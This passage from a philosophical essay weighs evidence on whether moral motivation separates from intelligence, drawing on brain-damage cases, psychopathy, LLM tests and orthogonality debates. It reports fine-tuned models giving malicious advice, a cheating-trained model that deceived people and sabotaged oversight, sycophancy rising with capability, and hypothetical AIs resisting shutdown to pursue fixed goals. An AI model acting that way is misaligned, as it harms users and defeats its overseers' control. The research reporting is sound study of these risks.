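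There were only six patients, and the difference between them and healthy people barely reached statistical significance, but it went in the same direction in all 13 difficult scenarios. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists other studies that found the same shift after ventromedial damage, frontal head injuries and a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite shift in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory. These patients were more reluctant than other people to harm one person to save several, and their skin responses showed greater emotional arousal.

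Frontal damage doesn't simply remove emotion and leave the rest of the mind unchanged. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, patients with ventromedial damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. The damage can also affect how patients understand other people. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that a group of 20 such patients had trouble reading emotions from nonverbal expressions. In *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found that patients also had trouble judging intentions, which people normally rely on when they condemn a failed attempt to harm someone.

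The case for separating cognition from feeling is therefore strong if "cognition" means what IQ tests measure, but weaker if it includes recognising what others feel and intend, as in Burnell and colleagues' scheme. Some of these patients would probably fall below the human median on social cognition, and their loss of feeling may be part of the reason.

### Whether psychopathic offenders know right from wrong

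Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little guilt or empathy, manipulation, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which a clinician completes from interviews and official records. If psychopathic people know right from wrong as well as others do, moral knowledge can exist without the motivation to act on it.

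In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) tested 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands on 21 of the dilemmas that Koenigs and colleagues had used. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic men. Yet all three groups gave similar answers to the dilemmas. Each group was less willing to save five people by pushing a man to his death than by turning a runaway vehicle towards him.

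The sample was too small to rule out a real difference. With groups of 14 and 35, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, or more than 13 points on an IQ test. In four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic men approved of the harm more often, by 20 to 40 percentage points. Because responses varied so much within the groups, these gaps could have been due to chance, or to the same shift that Koenigs and colleagues had found in their patients.

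Results from other studies of psychopathy and moral dilemmas conflict. One study compared psychopathic men with high and low anxiety, and only those with low anxiety were more willing than non-psychopaths to do personal harm for a greater benefit. The wording of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Koenigs and colleagues and Cima and colleagues both asked participants whether they *would* do something, not whether it was right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* separated the two questions and found a difference only in what people would choose to do. That result fits the claim that psychopathic people know what is right but lack the motivation to do it.

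A different test asks people to distinguish moral rules from conventions. Wearing pyjamas to a restaurant breaks a convention, whereas hitting the waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it. In early studies by James Blair, psychopathic offenders tended to treat both kinds of act as equally forbidden, which suggested that they didn't understand what makes an act morally wrong. But prisoners may also condemn both kinds of act because they want to seem reformed.

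Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to prevent this by making 109 offenders sort acts into the two categories. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately the offenders sorted the acts, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to say psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. Their conclusion is more cautious than the title of Cima and colleagues' paper, and it summarizes the evidence better.

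Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, objects that the sorting task was too easy. The offenders knew that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category, and an intelligent person could get many of them right by noticing how other people use the word "moral". He adds that offenders with greater emotional deficits did worse. On this interpretation, the test measured knowledge of what society considers wrong, which a person can have without seeing anything wrong with the acts. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment that asked some participants what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. People with more psychopathic traits seemed to differ from others in both their personal standards and their understanding of society's.

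Standard tests may also miss a difficulty specific to judgments about causing fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. It found that psychopathic traits did affect judgments about frightening someone.

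So there is fairly good evidence that people can give ordinary moral answers without being much moved by them. It is less clear that they understand morality as others do, and none of these tests measures motivation directly. Cima and colleagues inferred that the psychopathic men "don't care" from their diagnosis, their crimes and their weak emotional responses. But the other offenders had committed similar crimes, including murder and sexual offences, so crimes alone can't show that someone doesn't care. A person with poor self-control can do what he knows is wrong even though he cares about avoiding it.

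Moral motivation and intelligence can be separable even if psychopathic people aren't unusually clever. In Cima and colleagues' study, IQ scores were known for only seven of the 14 psychopathic men. These averaged about 82, compared with 93 for 13 of the other offenders, but with such small groups the difference could easily have been chance. Even a reliable correlation across thousands of people would be weak evidence about whether one capacity requires the other. If psychopathy and IQ had a correlation of −0.1, for example, each would account for only 1% of the variation in the other, and many intelligent people would have high psychopathy scores. Studies of prisoners can also give a misleading correlation if intelligent offenders are better at avoiding prison.

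### Damage in infancy

EVR lost much of his capacity for feeling after decades of learning how to treat people. In 1999 neurologists at the University of Iowa described two adults whose frontal damage dated from infancy. One, a woman of 20, had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. Both had attentive parents and well-adjusted siblings, yet both lied frequently, stole, threatened or attacked people, could not keep a job and showed no guilt.

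Their scores on six parts of a standard intelligence test fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the Iowa Gambling Task they kept choosing the $100 decks, as patients whose damage occurred in adulthood do. But unlike those patients, they also did badly on the tests of moral and social reasoning. In considering whether the man should steal the drug for his wife, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment. Such reasoning is typical of ten-year-olds, and most people outgrow it in early adolescence. They also thought of few ways to settle everyday disagreements, such as two people wanting to watch different television channels.

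The contrast suggests that feeling matters more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it. Similarly, someone who goes deaf at 40 can still speak, but a child born deaf finds it much harder to learn. A child who hits her brother normally feels bad when he cries or when her parents are angry, and this may help her learn why hitting is wrong. The Iowa researchers proposed that early damage disrupts the brain's response to reward and punishment, and therefore the learning that depends on them.

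Two patients can't establish this, especially as the woman had damage on both sides of the brain and the man only on the right. Both also failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, so their poor moral reasoning may have been part of a wider difficulty with learning rules or planning. Other young patients provide some support. *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome* cites studies in which adolescents with brain injuries gave less mature reasons for their moral decisions than healthy adolescents did. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old boy with neurological and psychiatric problems whose left ventromedial cortex had not formed normally. But cases of damage confined to this region so early in life are very rare.

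Psychopathy is a useful check because it also begins early in life. If children couldn't acquire moral knowledge without normal feelings, psychopathic offenders should do badly on moral tests, but the studies by Cima and Aharoni and their colleagues found no consistent deficit. Psychopathic people may have enough feeling in childhood to learn from, or they may learn the right answers from what other people say. The early injuries show one way moral learning can fail, but they don't show that feeling is the only way to learn.

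The two Iowa patients also come closest to being a counterexample to Hattiangadi's claim that the capacity for moral action is part of human intelligence. They scored normally on an intelligence test but showed little sign of moral motivation. She could reply that their failures at planning and social reasoning mean their intelligence was impaired. EVR and most of Koenigs and colleagues' patients don't settle the question either, because they still knew right from wrong and may have kept some capacity to act on that knowledge.

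## Evidence from AI systems on whether the capacities come apart

Researchers can run experiments on language models that nobody could run on EVR. They can copy a model, train one copy differently and compare the two, and they can ask each copy the same question hundreds of times. Their results concern either performance or disposition. Performance is how well a model answers questions such as what a widow probably feels or whether a lie is wrong. Disposition is what the model tends to do in other situations, such as when a user wants investment advice or lets it control a computer. Good performance may be weak evidence about disposition, just as nobody could tell how EVR was living from his answers on tests of social knowledge.

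### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists' tests of emotional intelligence measure performance, and language models do very well on them. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. On average, the models answered 81% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

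| What the test asks | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| What would most help someone in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| What someone probably feels, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% |
| Which two emotions a longer story describes | 85% | 67% |
| Which thoughts would help you when you are upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to respond to an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

In one question, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves the company, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

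The comparison probably favours the models, because the correct answers came from experts or psychological theories, and the models' training data presumably included a great deal of psychology. A kind person who disagreed with the theory about how to treat a crying colleague would lose marks.

The models might also have memorised the answers, since the questions for three of the tests are available online. But they led by 30 points on the test about one's own upsetting situations, whose questions are under copyright, though these could still have been in the training data. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for all five tests, and human raters found 88% of the new scenarios not very similar to any original. When 467 people took both versions, the new questions were as hard as the old ones overall, partly because large differences cancelled out. People scored 93%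 on the new version of one test and 69% on the original, but 47% on the new version of another and 68% on the original. A model that had only stored the old answers could not have written usable new questions.

Such scores don't measure whether a test-taker can calm himself when he is upset. In the test about one's own upsetting situations, he is asked to imagine that he has finished an important project and is irritated because his boss complains about the work he neglected meanwhile. He then picks the thoughts that would help, such as remembering the client's praise. A person who picks them knows how to calm down and may be able to do it when he is angry. The models scored 86%, but they didn't have to be irritated to do so. Schlegel and colleagues claim only that the answers are consistent with cognitive empathy.

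They also suggest that models could perform at their best in every conversation, because they don't have moods or get tired. Their experiment can't show this, since an ability test measures the best a test-taker can do, not what it usually does.

### Models facing tragic choices

A test can also check whether a model notices that a choice is morally difficult. At Harvard's Allen Lab, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, in *Crocodile Tears*, tested four models in April 2025, having registered their hypotheses in advance. They used three types of choice from an earlier study of people:

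- In a taboo trade-off, a value that people treat as sacred conflicts with an ordinary one, such as workers' safety with higher profits.
- In a tragic trade-off, two sacred values conflict, such as workers' safety and protecting the environment.
- In a routine trade-off, neither value is sacred, as when one job pays more and another has a shorter commute.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek V3 each completed the procedure 15 times, for a total of 60 trials. They rated how difficult each choice was and marked their decisions on a scale with a neutral midpoint.

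| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Chose Option 1 | Chose the midpoint | Chose Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

In taboo choices, the models always chose the sacred value over the ordinary one, and they rated tragic choices about twice as hard, so they were sensitive to what was at stake. But people in the earlier research found tragic choices the hardest and were split roughly evenly between the options. The models rated tragic choices no harder than routine ones and nearly always chose the same side, which was workers' safety in one scenario and flood prevention in the other. Hubbard and colleagues compare this to crocodile tears, because the models reported difficulty and then decided almost unanimously. They say the same behavior in a person would be a sign of duplicity.

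That comparison is too harsh. A doctor who always treats the patient in the most immediate danger may still find it hard to leave the others waiting. Running one model 15 times is also more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, and one person would probably give the same answer each time. The models were less firm about tragic choices than about taboo ones, too. Their answers averaged 2.65 for tragic choices and 1.48 for taboo ones, on a scale where lower numbers are closer to Option 1.

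Some of the agreement may reflect a tendency to choose whichever option came first. When the models took a side in a routine trade-off, they chose Option 1 in 26 of 29 trials, although neither option was morally better. Swapping the order of the options would show how much of the 52 out of 60 reflects a moral priority.

### Why a right answer may not show moral competence

In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in Nature for better tests of moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the proposal with comments from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The researchers use "moral performance" to mean giving morally appropriate answers. They use "moral competence" more strictly than usual, to mean giving such answers based on morally relevant considerations. Similarly, a student who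 copies the solution to a maths problem performs well without being competent.

A right answer may not be enough, partly because the model may have memorized it. Training text includes the standard moral dilemmas and what philosophers have written about them. The researchers therefore want cases that are unlikely to have appeared in training. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

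Answers can also depend on the format of the question. The proposal cites a study in which models gave very different, sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or required a brief answer in their own words. If a model answers that a lie is wrong in one format and acceptable in the other, at least one answer did not come from a judgment about the lie.

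The most useful part of the proposal is a test for relevance. A tester takes a case, such as a man who lies to his wife, and changes one detail at a time. The verdict should change if the lie is meant to protect a surprise party, but not if he tells it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. If five of ten variations are relevant, a model that always condemns lying will get those five wrong and the other five right, even though it judged the original case correctly.

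The last difficulty is that moral norms vary among cultures, which no clever test can change. The researchers think we may need a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

Existing tests mostly fall short of this proposal. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also criticise evaluations for focusing on whether models match human judgments. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* finds that tests define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about the same technology. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "the ability to act in accordance with moral principles", which no set of written answers could fully measure.

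Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates the models more highly, concluding that the best are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It invites doubters to ask one about any moral problem. This need not contradict May, since a model could give better moral arguments than most people without having reached its verdict through those arguments. People also sometimes reach a verdict first and look for reasons afterwards. Varying the details of a moral problem is therefore a fair test of both models and people, because it doesn't rely on their explanations of their own thinking.

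### Which moral scores rise with capability

If moral knowledge is part of intelligence, models that are better at mathematics and reading should also be better at recognising right and wrong. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on standard benchmarks into one capability score, much as psychologists calculate *g*. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on safety tests, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order. They scored every safety test so that higher numbers meant better conduct or knowledge.

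| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer that the user prefers | −66.8% |

The 82.2% correlation is about as high as the one between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests designed to measure similar things. So researchers could learn little from a model's ETHICS score that they didn't already know from its general capability. The more capable models were also more likely to agree with the user. This probably doesn't come from training on human approval, even though people like agreement, because Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation (−65.6%) among base models, which had not yet gone through that training.

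The MACHIAVELLI result is weaker evidence because most models had similar scores. A better player may also gain more power simply because it understands the game better, which makes it hard to separate skill from disposition.

Two parts of one social bias test show the same division. When the questions contained enough information to determine the answer, scores correlated with capability at 76.8%. When they didn't, and a biased model might fall back on a stereotype, the correlation was −37.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of what models tend to do often don't, but they warn against assuming this about any test without measuring its correlation with capability.

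Their correlations come from models of 2024 and earlier, which differed in many ways besides capability. An experiment that changes a single model can separate conduct from capability more directly.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues ran such an experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples paired a request for code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model encouraged users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to someone who wanted quick cash, and called for the eradication of humans. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

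*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the training examples contained secure code, or insecure code requested for an educational purpose. A teacher who asks for flawed code to show a class gets much the same code as a customer who doesn't know about the flaw, but only the customer has been wronged. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to make a model malicious. What the examples imply about the assistant's intentions also seems to matter.

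Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and produced correct and incorrect answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers in any field, but not after training on the correct ones. When a copy trained only on the incorrect car maintenance answers was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

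In these experiments the model imitated bad answers, so it might have picked up the character of whatever wrote them. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by training a reasoning model, o3-mini, with rewards instead of examples. A grading program rewarded worse answers more highly, and the model had to find them itself. The model still became misaligned in several fields, which suggests that these models learn broad misconduct easily.

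The size of the change varies widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a model trained on insecure code got worse on all six tests, by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on a general test of alignment. The paper also cites an experiment in which insecure code had no such effect on another model, Qwen3-32B. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the change as broad but uneven, with some questions bringing it out much more than others. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often but did not become malicious in general.

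*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models with better initial alignment had their alignment decline more when they were trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after correcting for model size. This may be partly because a model that already behaves badly has less room to get worse. The paper also warns that well-behaved models may just be more sensitive to any kind of fine-tuning.

### How much ability the altered models kept

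These results would be weak evidence about separability if fine-tuning had simply damaged the models. A damaged model might recommend something dangerous because it had lost the ability to recognize the danger. Domingues and colleagues warn that the usual measurements can register a loss of capability as misalignment. In those measurements, another language model grades each answer for alignment and coherence, and the result can change with the questions, the grader and the cut-off score.

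In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model trained on insecure code did 19.5 points worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of that drop could reflect lost knowledge rather than dishonesty, because Ren and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores had an 81.2% correlation with general capability.

To separate the two, Domingues and colleagues built a larger test that measures both capability and conduct, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It leaves out questions from the field covered by the model's bad training examples. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training examples. For 12 of the sets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. Fine-tuned models with nearly the same overall rate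 of misconduct often misbehaved in quite different ways, so the overall rate is not enough to show how a model misbehaves. Earlier work had suggested this, since training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on bad advice led them to make harmful recommendations.

Damage to the model's abilities doesn't explain the OpenAI results well. Wang and colleagues discarded incoherent answers and asked again. Even the list that began with robbing a bank was competent in the sense that its ideas were on topic and would bring in money. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had produced the misconduct, and training on just 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely. So few examples are unlikely to have restored lost knowledge, so most of the model's knowledge was probably still there. This doesn't tell us exactly how much ability remained,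 since a model can write coherently and still have become worse at physics.

Wang and colleagues also changed a model's conduct without further training. They used a program to break down the activity inside GPT-4o into about 2.1 million features, each of which tends to be active for a particular kind of text. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after fine-tuning, strengthened them one at a time, and found the ten that had the most control over misconduct. Strengthening the most important one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made such answers rarer in the fine-tuned models. In both cases they kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

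So the original model could already produce malicious answers, and fine-tuning changed how readily it did so. This fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a kind of character the model had learned from its original training text. Some reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona while working out their answers. But Domingues and colleagues say the cause remains contested, and other researchers emphasise the intentions that the training examples imply or the details of the training process.

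The fine-tuned models resemble EVR in that their conduct got much worse while they seem to have kept most of their tested abilities. Comparing them with the psychopathic offenders would require prompting a fine-tuned model to judge the acts it recommends. If it recommended robbing a bank but also answered that robbing banks is wrong, that would show a separation between moral knowledge and conduct. If it answered that robbing banks is fine, its moral answers would have changed along with its conduct, and the separation would be between conduct and other abilities, such as writing code.

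### Emotion concepts inside a model

A model's conduct might depend on something like emotion as well as on a persona. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotion concepts. According to a summary with the same title on OpenAI's community forum, these patterns, called "emotion vectors", directly influence the model's behaviour, decisions and task performance. If so, they do more than help the model name emotions in a story. Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, compares the work to psychiatric monitoring and intervention.

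It isn't surprising that a language model has such patterns, because it learns by predicting the next word in text that people wrote, and a character who has just been betrayed will speak differently from one who has just been promoted. Developers then train the model to play a character, the helpful assistant. Anthropic (2026) suggests that it may be natural for a model trained this way to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

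None of this shows that Claude feels anything. A novelist can use her understanding of despair to decide what a character does next without feeling despair herself, and the patterns in the model could likewise influence what the assistant does without anyone feeling the emotion. The forum summary also says that the finding doesn't mean the model has subjective experiences. Luo Lab considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

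But the finding does make it harder to describe models as merely knowing about emotions. Hubbard and colleagues assume that AI models can't feel guilt or sympathy, and they define moral sensitivity for machines without any emotional part. If patterns that represent emotions also affect a model's decisions, they share at least one function with human feelings. In the case of the nurse and the frightened patient, this would fall somewhere between recognising fear and being moved by it. Changing the model's behaviour can't show whether it also feels anything.

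### Whether competence tracks capability while conduct does not

The evidence for the first half of this claim is good if competence means giving the right answers. In 2024, ETHICS scores were closely correlated with capability, and by early 2025 ordinary chat models did much better than people on tests of emotional understanding. The evidence is much weaker if competence means what May and his co-authors mean by it. A model can get better at remembering verdicts and wording them well without getting better at responding to what matters in a case, and nobody could tell the difference from ETHICS scores alone.

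The second half is not quite right, because the more capable of Ren and colleagues' models tended to be more sycophantic. The fine-tuning experiments support the more careful claim that a model's capability doesn't determine its conduct. GPT-4o became malicious when it was trained on bad advice about cars and stayed harmless when it was trained on good advice. But training on one narrow kind of wrongdoing also changed how the models treated people in general, so different parts of their conduct seem to be more closely connected with one another than with ability.

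Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a reason to expect that a system can have some of these capacities without others. They list seven capacities that together let a system pursue goals, among them representing its surroundings, planning, and learning from mistakes. One of the seven is having goals or values, but the list doesn't include any particular ones. They mention emotion and self-regulation by norms separately, among the capacities of more sophisticated agents. A robot vacuum cleaner has several of the seven and can do its job without norms, and improving its planning wouldn't give it any.

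The problem also occurs in models that researchers have not deliberately trained to behave badly. Hubbard and colleagues recount that in 2025 OpenAI quickly withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users objected to its excessive flattery, which critics said encouraged dangerous behaviour. The complaints concerned the model's behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

Burnell and colleagues' scheme allows for two systems with the same cognitive profile and opposite propensities, and the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o are nearly such a pair. Under any definition of AGI that counts only what a system can do, both would get nearly the same rating. Hattiangadi could reply that neither version has the capacity for moral action, since a few thousand examples of bad advice can turn one into the other. But people's conduct can also change drastically, as EVR's did after his illness, and that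 doesn't show they were incapable of acting morally before.

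## What follows if intelligence and morality are separable

The original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o had similar abilities but behaved very differently. This doesn't show that a machine far more capable than GPT-4o could also behave badly, since greater intelligence might eventually bring better values. Many people who worry about advanced AI think it wouldn't, usually because of the orthogonality thesis.

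### The orthogonality thesis and the argument for existential risk

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental intelligence, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Besides the paperclip machine, Bostrom imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. He thinks such machines would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

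The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and morality are possible, so it could be true even if most intelligent machines turned out to be kind. In the same way, a rich person can be cruel even if rich people are kinder on average. The thesis also doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they wanted.

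A machine intelligent enough to discover what is right might still not do it. David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and not care. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

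He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning.

Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps, summarised in *Arguing orthogonality published form*. He argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist, that people who could build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence we could build directly or indirectly.

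A strange goal isn't necessarily dangerous, so Bostrom adds a second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. A machine whose only goal is to count sand can't count it after someone switches the machine off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own survival. More computers and energy would also help it count.

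Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out what they take to be the standard argument for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

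Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably. But they object that "intelligence" must then mean something different in each premise, so the conclusion does not follow.

In the first premise, a superintelligence is something like a person but much more capable. Bostrom's 2014 definition requires it to greatly exceed human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. In the second premise, intelligence is only instrumental, so it includes searching for means to a given goal but not assessing the goal. To repair the argument, we would need to use one meaning throughout.

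| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would people lose control? | Could it go with any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, because the machine could revise its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the machine might never look beyond its task | Yes |

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. People sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them. Someone brought up to make paperclips could decide that paperclips weren't worth a lifetime's effort and do something else. Since a superintelligence is supposed to exceed people in nearly every kind of thinking, Müller and Cannon see no reason why it couldn't do this too. They conclude that the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments if it were about general intelligence.

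If we use instrumental intelligence throughout, the thesis holds but the loss of control is harder to explain. The Go program AlphaGo has superhuman skill at reaching a goal, but it threatens nobody because it has no information about the world beyond the board. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply or no opponents would let it win more often. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer is no longer considering only chess moves but also the wider situation, which they regard as a mark of general intelligence.

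Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would need to think like the general, and they ask why such a machine would be unable to question its own goals.

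Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved AlphaGo and list thoughts it might have. The standard argument requires it to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. The argument apparently also requires it not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon consider the line between these two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

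They also discuss two assumptions that might rescue the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is really better than any other, so a machine would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They object that people who warn about extinction would then have to admit that extinction is bad only by their own ethics, and that they couldn't discuss it with someone who disagreed.

The other assumption is that a machine could see what is right without being motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon accept that this may be possible, but say that it needs a defence and that anyone who relied on it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The last claim is mistaken. A machine that knew it should stop making paperclips but carried on would have the combination of great intelligence and a worthless goal that Bostrom says is possible.

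### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answered them in the same year. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He starts from four explanations that Müller and Cannon give for how a superintelligence might keep a terrible goal:

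- It can't reflect on its goals. Häggström rejects this, because people can, and a superintelligence has every cognitive ability that people have.
- It can reflect on them but doesn't. He thinks it would think about its instrumental goals all the time, but that how often it examined its final goal might depend on its design.
- It reflects on its final goal but doesn't revise it. He thinks this is nearly always what would happen.
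- It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rejects this, because an AI's goal simply is whatever it acts to achieve.

The third explanation depends on what Häggström calls goal integrity. Suppose a paperclip machine considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals, it needs a standard for which is better. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly result in fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

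The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow view. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal all along would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that", not to maximise paperclips.

He does describe one way the machine's goal could change. A more powerful AI captures it and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds. The machine accepts and rewrites its goal solely because doing so serves the old goal, by leading to the most paperclips. Bostrom gives milder examples, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it.

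Häggström also answers the list of thoughts. Calling a thought "accessible" to a machine can mean that the machine can consider whether it is true, or that the machine can come to believe it. An intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it won't believe this, because it is false. It can also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility". If the phrase means winning fewer games of Go, the claim is false and the machine will reject it. If it means causing more suffering than pleasure, the machine may well agree and still kill everyone, because its goal is to win at Go, not to reduce suffering.

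This reply convincingly defends the line that Müller and Cannon find arbitrary. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine can think about anything, but its thoughts need not lead it to want any particular thing. A historian can understand exactly why a medieval knight thought honour required a duel without wanting to fight one.

Müller and Cannon's contrast also combines two distinctions. A system can be narrow or broad, and it can question its final goals or take them as given. AlphaGo is narrow and takes its goal as given, but a broad system can do the same. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers every computable environment, yet it is purely instrumental, since it only measures how much reward an agent earns. Even Müller and Cannon's general only changes an instrumental goal for the sake of a final one when she gives up a battle to win the war. Asking whether the war was just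 would mean questioning the final goal, which she doesn't need to do in order to win.

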